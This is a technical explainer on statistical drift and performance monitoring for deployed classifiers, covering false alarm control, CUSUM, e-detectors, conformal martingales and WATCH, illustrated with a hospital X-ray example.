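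False discovery rate control is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the average share of flagged features that haven't changed, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the k p-values and compares the i-th smallest with a limit of i × α/k. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that feature and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose α is 0.05, the four smallest of 14 p-values are 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.1. Bonferroni flags nothing, because none is below 0.0036. The first four Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143. The fourth p-value is below its limit, so the procedure flags all four features.

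On a day when nothing has changed, every flag is false, so the procedure can raise an alarm on at most 5% of such days, the same limit as Bonferroni. It can detect more changes than Bonferroni when several features change together, for example when a new scanner alters many measurements, but it may also flag more unchanged features on those days, which can mislead whoever investigates. The guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends newer versions for many monitors running at once, such as SAFFRON, which adjusts the level of each new test according to the results so far.

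Neither correction accounts for the number of days if it is applied to each day separately. With 50 features at a Bonferroni level of 0.001, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9% a day, which still gives about 18 days with false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the owner would have to divide 5% by 50 × 365 = 18,250 tests. The power in the example above would then drop from 31% to 3%, and restoring it to 80% would take a batch 3.9 times the original size. The owner would also have to fix the number of days in advance, though most monitors have no planned end date. Podkopaev and Ramdas say that such a correction is also too conservative because it ignores the dependence among the tests. They instead use anytime-valid tests, whose limit on the chance of a false alarm holds however often someone checks.

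The reference sample is one source of dependence between false alarms on different days. As Pullu and colleagues note, a monitor with a fixed reference compares every batch with the same data, so an unrepresentative reference sample makes false alarms more likely every day. If its average age is too low, each day's patients look too old. About one reference sample in 20 is off by at least two standard errors. When the error is exactly two standard errors and the reference sample is the same size as a batch, the false alarm rate for that feature is 22% instead of 5%. With a reference sample ten times the size of a batch, it is 8%.

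### Large batches

A hospital's mix of patients always changes slightly from month to month, and a drift monitor that tests a large enough batch will detect even a trivial change, raising an alarm that is correct but useless. Suppose the share of women rises from 50% to 50.5%. With a large reference sample, a test at the 5% level detects this 17% of the time in a batch of 10,000 patients, 88% of the time in a batch of 100,000, and practically always in a batch of a million.

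*Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) calls this the "vanishing p-value problem" and concludes that it makes hypothesis testing worthless for many big-data applications. That conclusion is too strong, because a p-value is still evidence about whether a change exists. The owner needs a separate measure of how large the change is.

One such measure is Cramér's V. For a feature with two categories,

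V = √(X²/N)

where X² is the chi-square statistic and N is the number of cases in both samples together. V runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike X², doesn't grow with the sample. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026), which deals with online experiments rather than classifiers, raises a flag only if the p-value passes a Bonferroni threshold and V is above 0.01. With two samples of equal size, a rise from 50% to 50.5% gives a V of 0.005, so it would raise no flag in a batch of a million. A rise to 52% gives 0.02 and would.

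The drawback is that the monitor no longer reliably detects smaller changes. Even when a change is exactly the minimum size, the estimate falls below the limit about half the time, however large the batch. Whether small changes are safe to ignore depends on what the monitor measures. If no event involving the inputs and labels has changed in probability by more than 0.5 points, the error rate can't have risen by more than 0.5 points, since "the classifier is wrong" is one of those events. Small changes in each feature separately don't limit the rise in error this way. In the marker example, accuracy fell by 30 points even though neither the marker rate nor the disease rate changed.

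An owner can also check in advance whether a test suits the batch. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) shows how to calculate the smallest shift that a test will reliably detect, given the two sample sizes and the estimated variances. The test will produce useless alarms if this shift is far smaller than the smallest one the owner cares about, and will miss shifts that matter if it is larger.

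Constant alarms on a large dataset may come from how the data was sampled. Pullu and colleagues tested a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each column raised an alarm on every batch, including unchanged ones, even with a Bonferroni correction. They traced the alarms to ID-like columns, whose values differed between the reference sample and the batches because of how the researchers had sampled them. Dropping those columns or changing the sampling would fix this, while a stricter threshold would only hide other changes.

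### Seasons and correlated cases

Standard tests assume that the cases in each sample are independent draws from one distribution. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) argue in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* that this assumption usually fails in practice. For example, different age groups may use an app at different times of the week, a news story can set off a surge of similar searches, and food orders vary with the weather.

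Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays a day, with 40% coming from the emergency department on weekdays and 60% at weekends. In the pooled reference data, the emergency share is 46%. A test that compares each day's share with that figure at the 5% significance level would raise an alarm on about 82% of weekend days and 20% of weekdays. That makes roughly 140 alarm days a year, although the weekly pattern never changes. With 1,000 X-rays a day, the test would raise an alarm nearly every day.

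Correlation between cases also raises the false alarm rate. If 100 X-rays come from 25 patients with four images each, the batch contains only 25 independent ages. A test that treats the images as independent underestimates the standard error of the average age by half, and its false alarm rate is 33% instead of 5%. A permutation test has the same problem if it shuffles individual images, because it separates images from the same patient. Shuffling whole patients corrects this, but the hospital would still need 400 images, at four per patient, to match the power of 100 independent ones.

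A general remedy is to run the monitor on data from a period when the classifier worked well, record the statistic for each day, and set the threshold so that few of those days would have raised an alarm. This accounts for correlated features, repeated patients and weekly cycles without having to model them. Pullu and colleagues used a similarly calibrated threshold when they inserted artificial changes into the Trendyol table. A fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of the strongly changed batches and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the unchanged ones. Another test, with a fixed threshold, had a false alarm rate of about 10%. When the changes flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels, neither test could reliably distinguish changed batches from unchanged ones.

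Replay needs a long history. With 100 good days, setting the threshold just above the highest value seen suggests a false alarm rate of about 1%. Even if the days are independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, or 13 false alarms a year. Any unnoticed failure during those days raises the threshold, and so does ordinary variation. In the hospital above, the weekend share is about 14 points from the pooled share, and the threshold must exceed that distance, so the monitor would miss a fault that moved the weekday share from 40% to 50%.

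Seasonal reference data avoids that loss. If the hospital compares weekends with past weekends and weekdays with past weekdays, the false alarm rate returns to about 5% and the weekday fault becomes easier to detect. Each comparison has a smaller reference sample, however, and weekends supply only two-sevenths of the data. For a yearly cycle, the hospital would need data from earlier winters, when it may have had different scanners.

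Shankar and colleagues built a system at Meta that keeps corrupted data out of a model's next round of training. It compares a summary of each new day's data with separate summaries of many past days, because comparing it with only the previous day or a single long-run average raised false alarms about weekends and shopping holidays. It also monitors correlated features as groups, so that one fault doesn't set off hundreds of alarms. In a case study on Instagram data, its precision (the share of alarms that were real) averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

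### Context-aware drift detection

Seasonal references work when the context falls into a few clear groups, such as weekdays and weekends. Cobb and Van Looveren developed a test for contexts of any kind, including continuous ones such as temperature. The owner names a context C that may vary freely. The test then checks whether P(X|C), the distribution of cases with the same context, has changed, and ignores changes in P(C). In their example, a batch of night-time photographs may consist entirely of wolves and owls, but an owl in a daytime batch should raise an alarm.

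The method adapts MMD in three steps:

1. Set aside some of the batch, for instance a quarter, and note the contexts of those cases.
2. For each of these contexts, compute an MMD from the remaining cases that gives weight only to those with similar contexts, then average the results.
3. Train a classifier to predict, from context alone, whether a case belongs to the reference data or the batch. Reassign cases at random with those probabilities and recompute the statistic many times to get a p-value.

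The third step replaces the ordinary permutation, which would give night-time photographs an equal chance of landing in either group. The shuffled groups would then have the same mix of day and night photographs, so the original difference in that mix could look like drift.

In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context raised the false alarm rate of ordinary MMD far above its nominal level, while the context-aware test's rate stayed at the nominal level. Cobb and Van Looveren also tried a simpler method, which was to pick reference cases whose contexts matched the batch and then run ordinary MMD. This worked for simple contexts but failed when the context was a classifier's probabilities for six image classes. The context-aware test was also better at detecting real changes because it avoided the noise that comes from comparing cases from unrelated contexts.

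In the six-class experiment, the test that ignores some changes was more powerful than ordinary MMD at detecting the rest when the images had changed within only one or two classes, and about equally powerful when they had changed within three or more. Making the detector less sensitive, which Cobb and Van Looveren describe as a common alternative, reduces unwanted alarms but also hides the changes that matter.

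The test only works for contexts that occur in the reference data, so a hospital with no night-time X-rays on file can't use it to check its first night shift. It is also designed to ignore changes in the mix of contexts, even when those changes cause harm. If a classifier is less accurate at night and the share of night-time images rises, its error rate rises but the test raises no alarm.

The choice of context therefore matters a great deal. Cobb and Van Looveren suggest the model's own predictions as one option, which would suit the marker example. The monitor would then not raise an alarm just because the classifier calls more patients sick. But among those patients, the share with diseased lungs falls from 80% to 50%, and the test could detect that drop if its features describe the lungs.

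### Benign shifts

Better statistics can't remove alarms about real but harmless changes. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run models at banks, online shops and technology companies. One participant said it was easy to see when metrics went up or down, but the "tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." Teams usually asked analysts whether an event such as a sales campaign explained a change, and rarely recorded such events in a form that a monitor could use.

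One team in that study reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals moved together, such as the rate of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. If two signals are independent and each raises a false alarm on 5% of days, both do so on only 0.25% of days. If each detects a failure 80% of the time, both detect it 64% of the time. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms from benign shifts much less, because an event such as a holiday can move both at once.

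*What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (2021) suggests suppressing alarms about features that hardly affect the model. Shankar and colleagues rejected this for Meta because many of its models, such as deep networks, have no clearly defined feature importances, and frequent retraining changes any that exist. Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change, then for a drop in performance larger than a set tolerance. This addresses the problem directly, but the second test needs labels.

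### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 2% of weeks contain a harmful shift, and that a weekly test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, counting alarms on benign shifts as false. In 1,000 weeks there are 20 harmful shifts, and the test detects 16. It also raises 49 false alarms in the other 980 weeks. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or 25%, are real. In general, if π is the share of periods with a harmful shift,

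share of alarms that are real = π × power / (π × power + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

Detecting every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 29%, because most alarms come from the 980 weeks without a failure. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% at the same power would raise the share to 62%. But if the owner cuts the rate only by tightening the threshold, power also falls. The next table shows the results of one test at different thresholds over 1,000 weeks with 20 harmful shifts.

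| False alarm rate | Power | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 1.3 | 196 | 9% |
| 10% | 88% | 2.5 | 98 | 15% |
| 5% | 80% | 4.0 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 59% | 8.2 | 9.8 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 13.8 | 1.0 | 86% |

The two-signal rule, with 64% power and a 0.25% false alarm rate, would miss 7.2 failures and raise about 2.5 false alarms, so 84% of its alarms would be real. It does better than the 1% row on all three measures, but this result depends on the signals being independent, both when the classifier is working properly and when it is failing.

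### Choosing a threshold from costs

The table doesn't say which row is best, because that depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a wasted investigation, and M the extra cost of missing a failure rather than catching it. The total cost over 1,000 weeks is

M × failures missed + F × false alarms

With F as the unit of cost, the totals are:

| False alarm rate | M = 5 | M = 50 | M = 200 |
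|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 202 | 260 | **453** |
| 10% | 110 | **222** | 593 |
| 5% | 69 | 249 | 849 |
| 1% | **51** | 421 | 1,653 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 688 | 2,751 |

When a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a wasted investigation, the best of these settings is 10%, at which 85% of alarms are false. A low share of real alarms is therefore not proof of a bad threshold. The same reasoning gives a rule for a single week, which is to investigate if

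probability of a harmful shift, given the data > F / (F + M)

For M = 50, this limit is about 2%, the same as the share of weeks with a failure, so the team should investigate whenever the evidence makes a failure any more likely than usual.

In the marker example, the classifier misses 150 more sick patients per 1,000 after the wards move. At 100 X-rays a day, that is about 105 more missed patients for each week the fault continues. This harm far outweighs the loss of a few days of an engineer's time, so the hospital should accept many false alarms.

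*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026), a review of 94 sources, lists a principled balance between sensitivity and false alarms as an open problem. The arithmetic is simple, but the owner of a new system rarely knows how often it will fail or how much power a test has against failures that haven't happened yet. Rough guesses are still useful because the cost changes slowly near the best setting. For M = 50, the cost at any false alarm rate in the table from 5% to 20% is at most 17% higher than at the best rate.

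### Alert fatigue

These calculations assume that someone investigates every alarm. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) report interviews with engineers who run models, and find that alarms often go uninvestigated. Engineers placed alerts on every feature and prediction, and many went off while the model was performing adequately. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, said "you typically ignore most alerts", and recalled only one in years that had justified getting up at night. Another said that new colleagues "freak out" during their first two turns on call, so they start by shadowing someone who knows the patterns. That engineer's company was building a second model to filter alerts by how often engineers had acted on similar ones. A third engineer said that nobody knew how to set the thresholds.

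In an account from Meta, engineers received an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. So many of the alerts were false alarms that the engineers silenced them. Some found that adjusting the thresholds by hand helped, but this took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

Surveys suggest that the problem is widespread, though they don't measure it precisely. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, about a third of whom described the challenges of monitoring. Of those challenges, 40% concerned extra work and expense, including alert fatigue from false alarms, and 31% concerned setup, including the choice of thresholds. In the 2026 review, 15 of the 94 sources reported problems with alert quality or thresholds. Drift alarms also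 compete for attention with other warnings. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that one system may also issue them for data quality, outliers, fairness, security and privacy.

Alarm fatigue changes which threshold is best, because a team can miss failures when it ignores alarms. At the 20% setting in the tables above, a team that investigates all 215 alarms catches about 19 of the 20 failures. If the number of alarms leads it to investigate only a random half, it catches about 9. At the 1% setting, there are only 22 alarms, and a team that investigates them all catches 12 failures.

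## Can a model be watched continuously with few false alarms?

If a hospital learns the correct diagnosis soon after each X-ray, it can monitor the classifier's errors directly instead of looking for changes in the images. It records a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each right one. In the marker example, the share of 1s jumps from 20% to 50% when the wards move. The monitor can also update after every case instead of waiting for a full batch. This detects a shift sooner, but the more often the monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm by chance.

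### Detectors that update after each label

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score S. The owner chooses two error rates in advance: p₀, the normal rate, and p₁, a rate worth detecting. After each case,

S = max(0, previous S) + ln(p₁/p₀) if the prediction was wrong

S = max(0, previous S) + ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it was right

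The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. If p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 20%, each error adds 0.693 and each correct prediction subtracts 0.118. At a 10% error rate, S tends to fall, but the maximum in the formula stops it from falling far below zero, so a long period of good performance doesn't slow the detection of a later failure. At a 20% error rate, S rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044 per case, so the detection delay is, to first order, h/0.044 cases. The average run length is at least e^h. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends this bound to many other detectors.

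| Threshold h | Average run length, at least | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 100 cases | 104 cases |
| 6.9 | 1,000 cases | 156 cases |
| 9.2 | 10,000 cases | 207 cases |
| 11.5 | 100,000 cases | 259 cases |

Making false alarms ten times rarer takes only about 52 more labelled cases. The bound is also conservative: at h = 6.9, a closer approximation gives an average run length in the tens of thousands of cases rather than 1,000.

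For the marker example, the owner would set p₀ to 20% and p₁ to 50%, and S would rise by an average of 0.223 per case after the wards move. With a threshold of 10.5, the average run length is at least 36,500 cases, or a year at 100 X-rays a day. The delay is about 47 cases, or half a day, plus the time to get the labels.

These results depend on the two chosen rates. With p₀ = 10% and p₁ = 20%, S rises on average only if the error rate is above 14.5%, so a lasting rise to 13% could go unnoticed for a long time. The bound on the run length holds only while the error rate is at most 10%. An owner who will tolerate 15% should set p₀ to 15%. At a 20% error rate, S then rises by an average of only 0.009 per case, and with h = 6.9 the delay grows from about 156 cases to about 760.

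The Page-Hinkley test does not need p₀ in advance. It replaces p₀ with the average error rate so far, x̄:

g = max(0, previous g + x − x̄ − δ)

Here x is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, δ is a small rise the owner is willing to ignore, and the test raises an alarm when g passes a threshold λ. If x̄ stayed at 10% and δ were 0.045, this would be the first CUSUM above on a different scale, with λ = 8.5 in place of h = 6.9. But x̄ also rises after a failure, though too slowly to matter if 10,000 good cases came first. After only 200 good cases, a jump to 20% raises g to about 5 on average, and then g falls again as x̄ keeps rising, so the test may never raise an alarm.

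The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, needs neither rate. After t cases, it computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores the p and s from the point where p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm at p_min + 3s_min. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the alarm comes about 240 cases later. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, the alarm takes about 640, because the old cases dilute the new ones. The multiples 2 and 3 come from the normal distribution for a single check, but DDM checks after every case, so they don't correspond to any known false alarm rate.

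ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, discards old cases that no longer resemble recent ones. It keeps a window of the last n cases and considers every way to split it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it drops the older part, and the owner can treat this as an alarm. With δ = 0.002 and 10,000 good cases in the window, the jump from 10% to 20% takes about 920 cases to detect. Here δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each case, not over the life of the monitor. At 100 cases a day, the guarantee alone would allow a false alarm every five days, though the formula is cautious and the actual rate is much lower.

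The four detectors can't be ranked by their delays, because their settings allow different numbers of false alarms and CUSUM has the advantage of being given both error rates. CUSUM is hard to outperform when the owner knows the normal error rate from a large reference sample. Shin and colleagues note that when both distributions are known, it has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length.

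### Why ordinary tests fail when repeated

Repeating an ordinary test on all the labels collected so far would be simpler, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. The test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. Ten checks at equal intervals as the data grows give a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and 50 checks give a 32% chance. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain, because a sample average eventually strays from the true mean by any given number of standard errors.

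Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem with simulated sequences of up to 1,000 zeros and ones whose true mean was 0.6. They computed the usual lower confidence bound for the mean, which should be too high only 10% of the time. The bound met this standard when they checked each sequence once, but when they recomputed it as new values arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%. An anytime-valid bound stayed within 10% both ways.

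They also tried to repair the ordinary bound with Bonferroni corrections that divide the 10% allowance among infinitely many checks, one after every 25 values. In one version, each check gets half the allowance of the previous one. The bound then stops improving as data accumulates, because the increasing strictness cancels the benefit of the larger sample. In this example, it levels off about 11.5 percentage points below the average. Shrinking the allowance more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th check, avoids this problem, but the anytime-valid bound was still tighter at every sample size they considered.

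### A test for harmful increases in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor to raise an alarm only on harmful shifts. It computes an upper confidence bound U once, for the risk on the reference data. It updates a lower confidence bound L for the risk in use with each new label or batch of labels, and this bound is valid at all times. It raises an alarm when L > U + tolerance. If the risk in use exceeds the reference risk by no more than the tolerance, this can happen only if at least one bound is wrong. Giving each bound a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

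The lower bound can come from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the true error rate could be as low as m, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + λ(z − m)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing z. If the true error rate is m or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. If the chance were higher, a bettor who stopped on reaching 1/δ would have an expected wealth above 1. L is the lowest error rate m against which the bettor has not yet reached 1/δ. A series of bounds that holds at all times in this way is called a confidence sequence.

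Uncertainty about the reference data makes the test less sensitive. In one of their simulations, 1,000 reference cases gave a U about 2.5 points above the observed error rate. If that rate is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, L has to exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm. A true rise from 10% to 16% exceeds the tolerance and so counts as harmful, but the monitor would probably never detect it, however many new labels arrived. With 10,000 reference cases, U would be only about 0.8 points above the observed rate, and the monitor could eventually detect the rise.

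In the experiment with handwritten digits, the test raised no alarms on clean images. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained five more networks, and moving the digit consistently harmed each of them. They also monitored a model for CIFAR-10 photographs that outputs a set of possible labels, designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. They set a tolerance of 5 points and added fog at three strengths, but only the thickest consistently led to an alarm.

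Another simulation resembles shortcut reliance. One class lay near the centre of a circle and the other around its edge, but the reference data covered only a third of the edge. A straight line separated the classes well in that data but failed once cases appeared around the whole edge. The monitor detected the failure after a small number of cases, even though the correct label for each point had not changed.

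The method needs labels for the cases the deployed model classifies. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts it to settings where these labels are scarce.

### When the failure comes late

The betting bound assumes that the error rate in use is constant. For data that keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which applies to the average error rate since monitoring began. This average can hide a recent failure. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate for 10,000 cases and then a 20% error rate. The average passes 15% only after another 10,000 cases. If L has to exceed 17.5%, as in the example above, the alarm comes at least 30,000 cases after the change, or 300 days at 100 X-rays a day. The test works as designed, but few owners care about the average since launch. In the image experiments, the altered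 data began with the first monitored case, so this problem did not arise.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one solution, which is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts just after the failure isn't slowed by good results from before it. However, the guarantee is weaker. If each test has a false alarm chance of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ cases. With δ = 5%, that minimum is only 20 cases, so an owner who wants a minimum of 10,000 has to set δ to 0.01%. The number of tests also grows without limit.

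Shin and colleagues combine such tests into a single number, which they call an e-detector. In betting terms, a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins at every case, and the monitor tracks the bettors' total wealth. If every bettor multiplies their wealth by the same factor f after a case, the update is simply

total = f × (previous total + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. CUSUM instead tracks the wealth of the most successful bettor, so it replaces the sum in brackets with the larger of the previous value and 1.

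The guarantee holds because the bets don't make money on average while nothing has changed. By the time of an alarm, the expected total is therefore at most the expected number of bettors who have joined. An alarm at threshold c means the total is at least c, so the expected number of cases before a false alarm is also at least c. The argument doesn't require the data to follow any particular distribution or the cases to be independent. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first methods with a proven bound on the average run length for many problems of this kind.

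Shin and colleagues tested the idea on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the margin of victory or defeat never exceeded 80 points, and looked for a change from an average margin of −1 or worse to one above 1. Because the size of the improvement was unknown, they averaged several detectors, each with different bets. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the combined detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

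Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, keep a single bettor but instead test whether the risk has been below a limit at every moment. After each case, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of 1 + λ(z − limit), and the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the risk has never exceeded the limit, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, even if the cases depend on one another.

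Changing the claim alone does not solve the problem of a late failure, because the bettor loses money while the model works well. Suppose the limit is 15% and the bettor uses the fixed bet that grows fastest at a 20% error rate. Starting at that error rate, the bettor needs about 330 cases to turn 1 into 20. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and then rises to 20%, the bettor has almost nothing left when it rises and needs about 29,000 more cases, nearly as many as the running average in the example above. Timans and colleagues derive a general result that the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the time before the failure.

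To prevent the losses, they have the bettor stop betting when the estimated error rate is below the limit. They also base the estimate on only a sliding window of recent cases, so that it can respond quickly, but they warn that a shorter window makes false alarms more likely. Ville's inequality still limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life if the window affects only the size of the bets, but not if the monitor also recomputes the wealth from the window alone.

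They tested the method on a growing share of unfamiliar images, on satellite photographs from the five years after the training data ended, and on naval turbines as they wore out. Of the methods with a false alarm guarantee, it had the shortest detection delays. Comparing the running average directly with the limit was faster but raised too many false alarms. That comparison left no margin for chance, so its false alarms are not evidence against the confidence bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

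### Conformal test martingales

All of these monitors need an error rate or a tolerance. A conformal test martingale, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, tests only whether the cases were equally likely to come in any order, as they would be if nothing had changed. It first scores how badly the model's prediction fits each case, using a measure such as the probability the model gave to wrong labels. The p-value of a new case is roughly the share of cases so far with a score at least as high, with ties broken at random. The p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but low p-values become more common if the model starts to fail.

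A bettor can exploit this by multiplying their wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. The multiplier averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the game is fair. Here is a short run:

| Case | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.24 |

By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 3.24 without a change is at most 1/3.24, or 31%, so reaching it is weak evidence of a change. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, the monitor raises an alarm only when the wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 12 cases because no multiplier exceeds 1.5. In the marker example, with a large fixed reference sample and a score of 1 for errors and 0 otherwise, reaching 100 would take about 47 cases after the wards move. In practice, because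 the bettor doesn't know whether p-values will become too low or too high, the bettor splits the money among betting on low p-values, betting on high ones, and not betting.

Podkopaev and Ramdas found serious weaknesses in this method. In a simulation, they raised one class's share of cases from 25% to 75%, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points. When the change came before monitoring began, the wealth did not grow, because the martingale compared only cases from the same shifted distribution. When the martingale processed 100 reference cases first, many runs still missed the change. Slow changes were also hard to detect, and a harmless one produced much the same wealth as a harmful one. After a detection, the wealth can fall again as shifted cases accumulate and no longer look unusual. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried only one score and one betting rule for classifiers,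 so a better design might detect more, but in any design of this kind, the wealth alone cannot show whether a change is harmful.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method to raise fewer alarms about benign shifts. It starts with a set of labelled reference cases, so it can detect a shift present from the first day. It then runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs and scores each case by its distance from its nearest neighbours. When its wealth passes a threshold, the system trains a classifier to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and weights the reference cases accordingly. The second martingale, which uses labels, then computes its p-values from the weighted cases.

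Comparing the two martingales helps diagnose the shift. If only the input martingale grows, the weights have corrected for a mild covariate shift. If both grow, the covariate shift is too severe for the weights to correct. If only the second grows, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, with a model that predicts a range of values meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. After 500 of 3,000 cases, they changed the mix of people without making the ranges less reliable. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did for the most severe. However, it depends on the model that estimates the weights. In one simulation,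 logistic regression could not distinguish the old inputs from the new and caused an unnecessary alarm, while a neural network avoided it.

They also measured the average number of cases it took to detect a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. The first two columns of figures are for a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for an average run length of 20,000 cases.

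| Data | WATCH, 1% | Risk test, 1% | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Restarted risk tests, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The risk tests are Podkopaev and Ramdas's, with the tolerance set to zero. WATCH detected shifts more than three times as fast as the single risk test, but was clearly faster than the restarted tests only on the superconductor data. It took less than a second to run, while the restarted tests took between 82 and 216 seconds. Part of its advantage may come from using the size of each error, whereas the risk tests used only whether the true value fell outside the predicted range. All three datasets involve predicting numbers, so the results may not carry over to classifiers.

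A more basic problem is that WATCH can treat a shift as benign when the model's owner would consider it harmful. In the marker example, suppose the inputs describe both the marker and the lungs. After the wards move, images on which the two disagree rise from 20% to 50% of the total, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. Accurate weights would count each such reference case 2.5 times. Errors would then look as common in the reference data as in the new data, and the second martingale would stay flat while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. As a partial safeguard, WATCH lowers the p-values whenever the model's prediction set has to include every possible label. A hospital that uses only the most likely label should still monitor the error rate separately.

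In a later version of the paper, Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem that the weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data. They added a condition they call bag sufficiency, under which each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They show that without this condition, a bettor can make an average profit of 8.3% on a bet even when the monitor's assumptions about the shift are correct, and Ville's inequality fails. Independent cases satisfy the condition, so the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

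The second gap, which matters more in practice, is that every p-value uses the same reference cases once the weighting begins, so the p-values are no longer independent. The guarantee then requires either fresh reference cases for each new case or a reference set large enough to match the true distribution of scores. With a small fixed set, a bettor could eventually profit from chance differences between that set and the true distribution, causing a false alarm.

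### Two kinds of guarantee

Some of these methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while others limit how often false alarms occur. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a detector of each kind. The one that limits how often false alarms occur has an average run length of at least A, and its chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. For a hospital with 100 X-rays a day and A = 36,500, that chance is at most 1.9% in the first week, but the bound reaches 100% over a year.

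The second detector limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. It also starts a new bettor at each case, but later bettors begin with less money, so their starting amounts total at most 1. For example, the bettor who joins at case s could start with 1/(s(s + 1)). A late failure then takes longer to detect, because the bettors who could profit from it start with very little. The table shows the approximate delay when the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, using the bets of the first CUSUM above.

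| Good cases before the failure | Average run length of at least 36,500 | 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 237 cases | 379 cases |
| 10,000 | 237 cases | 482 cases |
| 1,000,000 | 237 cases | 690 cases |

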